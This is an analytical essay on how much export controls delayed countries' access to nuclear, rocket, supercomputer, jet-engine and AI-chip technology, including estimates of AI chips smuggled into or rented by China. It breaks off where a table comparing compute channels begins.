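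Based on Hymans's averages, supply controls plausibly delayed states that eventually succeeded by roughly two to four years. The successful later projects took about ten years longer than the early ones, which averaged seven. Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to bad management and only part of it to outside pressure, so supply controls account for less than five of those ten years. The estimate rests on only three successes. It may also be too low, because the engineering had become easier since the 1940s. Later projects should therefore have taken less than seven years, and there may be more than ten years of slowdown to explain. The projects that failed have no end date, so their delay can't be calculated.

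### Treaties, allies, bombs and lost interest

Other factors besides supply controls also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, with the pivotal role in halting it. The treaty had 57 parties at the end of 1970 and has 191 today. It did not stop secret programmes in Iraq and Iran, and North Korea left it. But Kemp's list of successful centrifuge builders supports the view that motives matter more than access, since it includes Italy and Sweden, which could have gone on to make weapons and did not. Kemp thinks that most such countries were content with the capability, valued their economic and security ties with the United States, and saw restraint as part of being a responsible state.

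The effects of alliances are particularly hard to separate from those of supply controls. In the mid-1970s South Korea agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, then cancelled the purchase under American pressure. The cancellation counts as a success for supply controls, but the United States had leverage because it defended South Korea. It would have had much less over a country that did not rely on American troops.

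Military attacks have a mixed record. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor site in 2007 apparently set that programme back badly. In Hymans's account, its 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor instead advanced Iraq's programme. Saddam Hussein had jailed or dismissed many of Iraq's nuclear officials and scientists, and after the attack he released the best of them from house arrest and started a dedicated weapons project. Sabotage is less likely to rally scientists behind their government, but its effects can be brief. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment in 2010, and four years later Iran had more centrifuges than ever. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, Iran had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent but had not built a weapon.

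Iran also shows that forecasts are a poor guide to when a country would have built the bomb without controls. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates had Iran acquiring the bomb by 2000. The date then moved to 2005, 2010 and 2015. American analysts in 1949 had overestimated how much denial would delay a bomb. Fifty years later, analysts were counting Iran's centrifuges and, Hymans argues, ignoring how badly its managers ran the program.

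Some analysts think failed projects failed because they lost political support. Hymans believes instead that leaders lose interest when a programme is going badly, and France's did well with only lukewarm support from its leaders. If he is right, the controls were partly responsible for ending some programmes that governments appear to have abandoned by choice, since shortages and faulty smuggled parts help make a programme go badly. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it. It was also seeking relief from sanctions, and most of what it had already bought was not working. Its leaders might have dropped the project without the interception, or kept paying for it for another ten years.

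## How long did countries take to build what they were denied?

Countries that lost access to a foreign supplier and built the technology themselves took from about a year to more than two decades. Libya bought most of a centrifuge plant but could not make it work. The times depend heavily on when the work began. Counting from the date of a ban understates how long a substitute took if engineers had started on it years before, and overstates the ban's effect if they would have been slow anyway.

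| Country and technology | Denied | Home effort began | First working substitute | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, cryogenic rocket engine | 1992–93 | 1971, with long breaks | January 2014 | Send a two-tonne satellite towards a high orbit |
| Argentina, Condor II missile | From 1987 | Early 1980s | None | Never flew |
| India, supercomputer | Mid-to-late 1980s | 1988 | July 1991 | About a billion calculations a second at peak |
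| China, supercomputer processors | 2015 | Well before 2011 | June 2016 | Run the world's fastest computer |
| China, fighter engines | 1989 | 1980s | About 2010 | Power older types of fighter |

### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which stay liquid only below −253°C and −183°C respectively. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so the rocket can carry a heavier satellite. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for a new rocket, the GSLV, which would lift communications satellites of about two tonnes. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, lists the first flights of such engines: the United States in 1963, Japan in 1977, France in 1979, China in 1984 and the Soviet Union only in 1987.

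India had worked on cryogenic rocket engines, off and on, long before sanctions. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, a team of seven began in 1971 and ISRO closed the project in 1974. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its cryogenic technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO declined so that its engineers could concentrate on a simpler French-designed engine. A new study team wrote a 15-volume plan in 1983, and engineers tested a small engine in about 1987. By then ISRO had estimated that it would need 15 years to develop a full-size engine on its own, or six if it imported the technology. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and France now wanted a thousand times its earlier price. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two finished rocket stages and the technology to make more.

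The sale fell under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the seven largest Western economies had set up in 1987. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), its members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to the most sensitive items, including rocket stages and large engines, and never sell factories for making them. The limit for an engine is a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. According to ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage*, the stage India eventually built produces 73.55 kilonewtons for 720 seconds. That is about 53,000 kilonewton-seconds, 48 times the limit.

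Nobody uses cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles. The official worry was that India would learn how to join rocket stages, a skill that long-range missiles also require. But India already had much of that skill, since it had put a satellite into orbit with its own multi-stage rocket in 1980.

In November 1990 the US Congress required sanctions on companies that broke the regime's rules. According to Bowen, Congress passed the law over the Bush administration's objections and was especially concerned about firms that had supplied Argentina's Condor II missile. This account is more convincing than the claim in The Week's opinion article *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) that the law was aimed at countries like India. In May 1992 the administration used the law to ban American trade and government contracts with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years.

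The sanctions did not stop the sale, so in 1993, to get Russia to back out, Washington offered it $400 million of work connected with the space station and the right to launch nine satellites into high orbits at near-Western prices. Russia, which was short of money, withdrew the technology transfer and sold India finished stages instead, eventually seven.

ISRO's chairman said in July 1993 that an Indian engine would be ready to fly in about four years, but ISRO's engineers privately expected it to take ten. The project began in April 1994, and the engineers copied the Russian design so that their stage could replace the imported one directly. According to *Indigenous Cryogenic Technology* (Thakur, 2014), they had drawings based on documents received from the Soviet Union. Even so, they took considerable time to master vacuum brazing, which they used to join metal parts of the thrust chamber.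 The turbopump was also difficult because gas at more than 500°C drives its turbine, while its pump moves hydrogen at −253°C.

Indian engineers first fired an engine on the ground in February 2000, and in March 2002 one ran for 12 minutes, about as long as it would in flight. The first Indian stage flew in April 2010 and failed when a fuel pump shut down. After about 35 more ground tests, a second Indian stage put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into its planned orbit on 5 January 2014.

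ISRO forecast that the 1991 contract would give India the engine in 1997, so losing the technology transfer appears to have delayed it by 17 years. That is probably too many, because ISRO's forecasts were optimistic. It had expected to need 15 years without help and took nearly 20, even with Soviet drawings. If the import route had overrun by the same proportion, India would have had the engine in 1999, making the delay 15 years. If that route had taken twice as long as planned, India would have had the engine in 2003, and the delay would still be 11 years. These estimates rest on one agency's forecasts.

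ISRO's earlier choices also lengthened the gap. If it had accepted the French offer or kept the 1971 team together, it might have had an engine before the missile regime existed. It made those choices before the sanctions and would have made them anyway, so the delay they caused can't be attributed to the sanctions. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) also cautions against blaming denial for everything, and attributes the slow progress after 1994 to technical difficulty, not to shortages of money or poor leadership.

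The long delay was in making the engine. India flew the GSLV with Russian stages from April 2001, about five years after its original target. These stages were heavier and less efficient than promised, so the first flight carried 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. Frontline counts only two full successes in six flights. In the meantime, India launched most of its large communications satellites on foreign rockets, so its television and telephone users waited little, and the government paid foreign launch companies.

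Baskaran (2000), in *The impact of export controls on indigenous technology development*, concluded that controls had caused "only small delays" to India's space programme, because the missile regime arrived after India had learned the basics. That was fair for the programme's other rockets, but the cryogenic engine did not fly until ten years after the paper. Baskaran also argued that controls do most harm while a country is still learning a technology. India was at that stage with cryogenics in 1992, so this argument fits the engine's long delay better than the conclusion about small delays does.

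India developed missiles without waiting for the engine. By 2006, it had tested one with a range of 2,000 kilometres and was building another with a range of 3,000 to 5,000 kilometres (Graham and Mistry, *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, 2006). The delay mostly affected civilian launches, which the regime's founders had said they did not mean to restrict.

### Argentina's Condor II

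After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina's air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands. The Condor II was meant to carry a 500-kilogram warhead more than 1,000 kilometres. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, the project was based in Argentina but relied mainly on foreign money and expertise. Iraq promised over three quarters of the money, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as go-between. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms took part. A West German company worked on guidance and assembly, an Italian one on motors, and a French one on guidance and control. By 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes but had not flight-tested any, and the guidance system still did not work properly.

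The regime's early controls did little to stop this trade. Bowen reports that in the winter of 1987–88, months after the regime's launch, many West European firms turned out to be supplying the project, even though several of their governments were members. Swedish and Swiss suppliers were outside the regime.

Prosecutions and diplomatic pressure did more. In 1988 American authorities charged an Egyptian-born engineer, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials. Egypt dismissed its defence minister over the smuggling and left the project in 1989, the same year Iraq stopped paying. NTI links Iraq's decision to the strain of its war with Iran and low oil prices, while Arms Control Today's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* says that Iraq had turned to building its own missiles. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, cited by NTI, estimated that Argentina would have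 needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone. By 1989 Argentina's inflation had reached 40 percent a month.

In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, that the country risked losing American credits. Menem ended the missile project within about a year, over the air force's objections. Argentina had dismantled the missile by 1993, the year it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. Argentina's defence minister said the country would soon need high levels of technical cooperation (Los Angeles Times, *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, 1993). The United States had already agreed to sell the country advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems.

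Bowen credits the cancellation largely to the embargo and American pressure. In the Arms Control Today article, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu calls the embargo a contributing factor and thinks political change in Argentina and better relations with its neighbours mattered at least as much. Sidhu's view fits the dates better, since the money ran out before the controls had tightened much. But the embargo did matter, because foreign firms were supplying the guidance system, the part that still did not work, and Argentina had no obvious way to replace them.

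Argentina stopped trying, so this delay can't be measured in years. Mistry's *Beyond the MTCR* (2003) concludes more generally that the regime may weaken a government's determination for a while but cannot prevent it from building missiles. India could continue after losing a supplier because it had an experienced rocket agency and paid for the work itself, whereas Argentina lost its suppliers, its funder and its access to credit within about two years.

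Sidhu reports that even the regime's keenest supporters accept that it did not significantly slow the missile programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The regime may have helped some of these programmes by rallying support for them at home. Indian officials cited foreign embargoes as a reason to develop their own missile parts.

### A supercomputer in three years

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting, and the US government refused. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by C-DAC, the government centre that built the replacement, does not name the machine. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) identifies it as a Cray Y-MP, dates the refusal to about 1988, and says American officials feared India would put the machine to military use. India made more than one request, which may explain the different dates. It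 eventually got a smaller Cray for its forecasters.

India's government set up C-DAC in 1988 and asked it for a computer with a peak speed above one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work. This first machine was weaker than the Cray Y-MP India had wanted, which had a peak of about 2.7 gigaflops in its full configuration.

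A Cray had a few very fast processors, whereas the PARAM had dozens of slower ones working in parallel. The PARAM came close to its peak speed only if programmers could divide a problem into pieces that the processors could solve at the same time. India had built a substitute for the Cray, but it still imported the processors, which were British.

Opponents of the Cray sale counted all this as a success. Gary Milhollin, who ran an American project against the spread of nuclear weapons, said in a press report reproduced by the website Cray History that India's having to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". If the aim was to keep a powerful computer from Indian weapons designers, the policy probably delayed them by about three years and left them with a weaker machine.

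But the refusal seems to have brought forward India's ability to build supercomputers, since the government created C-DAC because it could not buy one. By 1998 the centre had a machine a hundred times faster. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. The PARAM supports that claim better than the cryogenic engine does, because although India gained an engine industry too, it had less effective rockets for more than a decade while it waited.

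### When computers became too common to control

Seymour Goodman, who had earlier studied the Soviet copies of IBM machines, was meanwhile leading research at Stanford University on which computers the American government could still keep from a determined buyer. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, concluded that the government could not effectively control some computers at all, and tried to define the limit of what it could control.

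A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out the assumptions behind such controls: some important military problems need a very fast computer, a country of concern has the skill to work on them, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. A licensing threshold must then be low enough that buyers need a licence for any machine powerful enough for the military problem, but high enough that officials don't waste effort on machines that anyone can get. This lower limit rises every year as ordinary computers improve, and no sensible threshold remains once it passes the speed that the military problem needs.

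The performance threshold for US export controls on computers rose quickly in the 1990s. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Two years later a Stanford team considered controls below 7,000 MTOPS increasingly ineffective, and the government relaxed its rules in 1996.

In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found that the Stanford study lacked evidence that such computers were available worldwide or that officials lacked the resources to control them. The study also had not examined how countries of concern could use the computers in weapons work. These were serious gaps in a study that had just changed national policy. But the criticism concerned which computers could be controlled in 1995, and it was hard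 to dispute that control was becoming more difficult.

Clusters made export controls on high-performance computers even harder to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes a high-performance computer as either one large machine or a group of easily available workstations or personal computers. Officials can refuse to license a large machine, but to stop clusters they would have to control computers that ordinary offices buy. India had shown with the PARAM that a government could build a supercomputer by combining modest processors, although a single fast machine was still better for problems that are hard to split among processors.

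### China's Sunway TaihuLight

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to several Chinese supercomputing centres, which it suspected of work on nuclear weapons. In June 2016 China took first place in the world supercomputer ranking with the Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi that reached 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second. TOP500, which compiles the ranking, wrote in its *Highlights* (2016) that the computer's 40,960 processors were "exclusively designed and built in China". The timing alone does not show that the ban delayed China by a year, or that it led China to develop the processor.

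The dates rule out the second idea. Chip design takes years, yet Chinese engineers announced the processor technology at a conference in 2015, within months of the ban, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). The same research centre had installed an earlier machine, BlueLight, in 2011. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* reports that BlueLight's processor was already the third generation of the ShenWei line, so China must have begun the line well before 2011. That processor had 16 cores, the units that do the calculating. The 2016 chip had 260 and could do about 3 trillion calculations a second, roughly 22 times as many as its predecessor.

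The ban probably caused almost no delay to TaihuLight, which took first place on schedule, so the year between the ban and the ranking is a poor measure of the ban's effect. Tianhe-2, a separate Chinese computer that used Intel chips and had led the ranking until then, is a better guide. It was due for an upgrade with new Intel chips, but its engineers fitted Chinese ones instead, and the improved machine appeared in the ranking in June 2018, about three years after the ban. The ban therefore seems to have delayed the upgrade by up to three years.

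TaihuLight was also a narrower achievement than its ranking suggests. Each processor had only 32 gigabytes of an older kind of memory, which limited the machine on problems that move a lot of data. It has still lasted well, ranking 24th in November 2025 with its original equipment, according to Lafayette's *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*.

TaihuLight is weak evidence about how fast Chinese chipmakers can replace imports in bulk. A government that needs one supercomputer can accept expensive chips, poor manufacturing yields and custom software, but it would struggle to supply a whole economy that way.

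### Why jet engines took so long

China had far more trouble with fighter engines. The United States and European governments stopped selling China arms after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Chinese engineers had begun work on the WS-10, a modern fighter engine, a few years earlier. It entered regular service only around 2010, and the air force distrusted it for some time afterwards. Russia sold China engines for its fighters throughout this period, but sold it far less of the knowledge needed to make engines.

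Jet engines are hard to build because their turbines must withstand extreme heat. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same engine weight. In a modern fighter engine the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, which survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single metal crystal with fine channels for cooling air. A blade with a small flaw may pass inspection and then break after a few hundred hours. A competitor can cut up a good blade and measure it, but can't learn from it how fast the maker cooled the mould or how many castings the maker scrapped before it could produce good blades reliably.

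*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues from problems of this kind that copying a weapon saves little time or money. Weapons have become vastly more complex, they write, so a copier now has to master far more parts and far more ways in which the parts can interfere with one another. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit. Engineers and technicians hold it as skill and experience and never write it down fully, so it is missing from plans and stolen files. A copier therefore has to build up nearly the same laboratories, test facilities and experienced workforce as the original maker.

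They contrast China's aircraft industry with German shipyards before the First World War. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later because its shipyards could already do most of what the new design required. China's aircraft industry could not make a similar jump to stealth fighters or to the engines they need. Their 2019 article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, so a nearly correct copy can still be useless.

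India's experience with rocket engines suggests that working beside experienced people teaches much that documents do not. ISRO had Soviet drawings for the cryogenic engine but still needed almost 20 years to fly it successfully. For the French engine, about 35 ISRO engineers spent a total of 100 person-years working in France, and the resulting Indian version became the mainstay of ISRO's rockets. The comparison is imperfect because the French engine was simpler and easier to make.

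If the argument is right, spying and smuggling undo less of a denial regime than people fear, but the regime also accounts for less of the gap, because a country that could buy the plans legally would have struggled too. One test is the Spey, a British fighter engine. Rolls-Royce sold China a licence to make it in 1975, when relations with the West were improving, and provided technical help. Chinese factories could not reliably produce the engine with Chinese parts until the early 2000s, more than 25 years later. Chinese engineers developed another engine, the WS-10, mostly without such help in a little over 20 years.

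The Spey comparison is also imperfect, because in the 1970s China was much poorer, its industry was recovering from the Cultural Revolution, and its air force had few aircraft that needed the engine. A Western company willing to train Chinese engineers in the 1990s might have achieved far more. Still, if the embargo explained most of the lag in jet engines, there should have been a clearer difference between the two projects.

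Horowitz and Pasandideh challenged the article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. One weakness of the article is its choice of examples, since stealth fighters and their engines are among the hardest things to copy. China did much better with ballistic missiles, drones, warships and supercomputers. With supercomputers, it could make up for weaker processors by using more of them, which isn't possible with turbine blades.

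China may also not need to match the best Western weapons. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014, argued that most Chinese weapons were still worse than the top Western ones but much cheaper and good enough for many buyers. It attributed China's progress to sustained spending on research, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage". Spying seems to have helped China most when its factories could already use what the spies brought back.

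China's engines have improved since Gilli and Gilli wrote. By 2021 its J-20 stealth fighter was flying with a version of the WS-10 instead of Russian engines, and by 2023 China was flight-testing the more powerful WS-15, designed for the J-20. This progress weakens any suggestion that a lack of unwritten know-how can shut out a determined country permanently. It still fits their narrower claim that copying saves little time. China needed more than three decades of work to reach this point, and American engines of the J-20's generation had entered service in 2005.

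## How many restricted AI chips reach China anyway?

AI developers, like the builders of China's supercomputers, can make up for weaker processors by using more of them. US controls on AI chips therefore have to limit the total computing power, or compute, that Chinese firms can get, and finding a few restricted chips in China shows little about whether the controls are working. Chinese firms get compute by buying foreign chips legally, using Chinese-made chips, smuggling in restricted ones, and renting chips in data centres abroad (remote access). Two estimates from 2026 suggest that smuggling and remote access together supply about half of Chinese firms' compute.

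### What each rule closed and left open

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. The limits covered the A100 and H100 made by Nvidia, which dominates the market. Nvidia redesigned both for Chinese customers as the A800 and H800, keeping the calculating speed but slowing the connections between chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, estimates that Chinese firms bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year they remained legal.

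In October 2023 Commerce sharply cut the permitted calculating speed, which ended those sales. The new limit still allowed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the calculating speed of Nvidia's H200 but unusually fast memory. That made it poor for training AI models but good for running them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s.

The US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. It is debatable whether the resulting shortage counts as delay attributable to US controls. Beijing chose to restrict imports, but might not have if Washington had not shown that it could cut off the supply.

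Chinese-owned companies outside China could get restricted chips more easily. They had needed a licence since November 2023, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this gave such companies a way to get chips for a year. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. It is unclear how many chips reached these companies, and data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

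In January 2026 Washington loosened the export rules for the H200, a far better chip than the H20. The Commerce Department now considers licence applications case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. The Federal Register notice (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test the product in the United States, and exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its April count because Chinese orders were still unconfirmed.

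None of these rules stopped Chinese firms from renting restricted chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence if the exporter knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. About 760 H100s would reach it. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

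A data centre can still rent compute below the threshold to Chinese customers. An operator might also serve more of these customers by splitting them among sites that do not share work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

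### Counting smuggled chips

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the think tank IAPS, described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent". By 2024 it had become an open trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

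CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on to China. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers, order in bulk from server makers and send part of each order to China. The researchers ran the model many times with random values for the number of fronts and the size of their orders. Their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

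Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many restricted AI chips were smuggled into China through 2025, measured in H100-equivalents by computing speed. The first method adds up the chips that court cases and press investigations reported leaving legitimate channels, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gives a median of 530,000. The second estimates the size of the Chinese market for smuggled chips from the number of vendors and how many chips each sold, and gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

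| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, December 2026 | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

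The three think-tank and newsletter estimates are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The estimates also depend heavily on a few large cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known allegations. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro case became public.

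In the largest case to reach the courts, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues in March 2026. They allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China through intermediaries in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, though prosecutors appear to think that more than half of the total arrived. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

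The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That range puts the total at 1.25 to 10 times the known number. Little of the smuggling shows up in public documents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or about half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro case.

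### Does the trade data show 1.5 gigawatts?

The highest prominent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. SemiAnalysis tracks the chip supply chain and says that far more chips leave the factories than data centres outside China report having. Much of the supporting data is private, but the article also cites public trade statistics as evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there.

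This mismatch alone is weak evidence that restricted chips reached China. China records imports by country of origin, while Taiwan records exports by destination, so a server made in Taiwan and sold to China through Malaysia widens the mismatch whether or not it contains a restricted chip. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which Taiwanese firms may legally sell to China, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge.

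Their better evidence is the average price. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average $350,000–450,000 each, and the average jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so AI servers must account for most of the value. Malaysian customs seizures broadly support this. The October seizure described in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) contained 30 servers, or about $407,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. But 72 AI servers seized in June were worth $13 million, about $180,000 each, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). At these prices, an average of $400,000 leaves little room for cheap machines.

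A shipment's price does not show whether it was licensed. Exporters could apply to sell H200s to China from January 2026, the year the average price jumped. Licensed sales probably explain little of the Malaysian trade, however, because licensed chips had to go through American testing and had no obvious reason to pass through Southeast Asia.

The trade data also accounts for far less than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such servers in the public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that buys about 220,000 chips. Those chips would draw 0.44 gigawatts even at two kilowatts each, a generous allowance for cooling and other equipment. The rest must have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but their supporting data is available only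 to subscribers.

The total is still plausible. At one to two kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 was 466,000 actual chips, 280,000 of which arrived in 2025. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would have reached about 750,000 by the end of 2026. Reaching 1.5 million would have required nearly four times that rate. The lower end fits the other evidence much better.

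Juniewicz applied the trade-data argument more narrowly for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is similar in size to the largest alleged smuggling schemes, though some of it could be legal trade through a third port.

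Nvidia denied for years that diversion was a problem, and in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of it. *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he changed position in early December 2026. Two months earlier, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Huang's admission confirms that diversion happened but does not show how many chips were involved.

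### Renting what they could not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent restricted chips legally in a foreign data centre if it was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a forbidden use. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in May 2026 that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. The companies probably preferred third countries to the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

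ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese firms seem able to use this compute for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to distant data centres, but the chips that need to exchange data constantly during training sit in the same building, and Carnegie's account suggests that Chinese firms trained leading models remotely.

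Rented compute inside the United States is even harder to count. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute. The calculation does not show how much Chinese firms have rented.

Washington chose for years to let Chinese firms rent chips overseas. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could already have restricted renting through conditions on chip exports, but Carnegie thinks officials did not see it as an imminent threat. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill against such renting. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began to map how Chinese firms rented chips overseas only in August 2026.

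### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

A cloud company that legally rents out chips can hide smuggling more easily, because it has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips at a time. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company founded in 2023, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, those imports contained at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the roughly 50,000 missing processors went to China, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none did.

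Officials were slow to act on these suspicions. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) and *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, 2026) report that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials in charge, and that the Justice Department later took over. On 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which bars firms from receiving controlled American goods without a licence. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that the company made substantial imports after that. A supplier's ban may achieve little if the customer can buy the same chips from server makers.

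The bureau is also small for its task. CNAS put its total budget at $191 million in 2025 and its enforcement budget at about $55 million, which had fallen in real terms as its responsibilities grew. Smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit. The bureau depends on help from other governments, such as Malaysia, which began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025 under US pressure. The two Malaysian seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million together, about 1 percent of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case.

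### How large each channel is

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate puts all four channels on the same scale:

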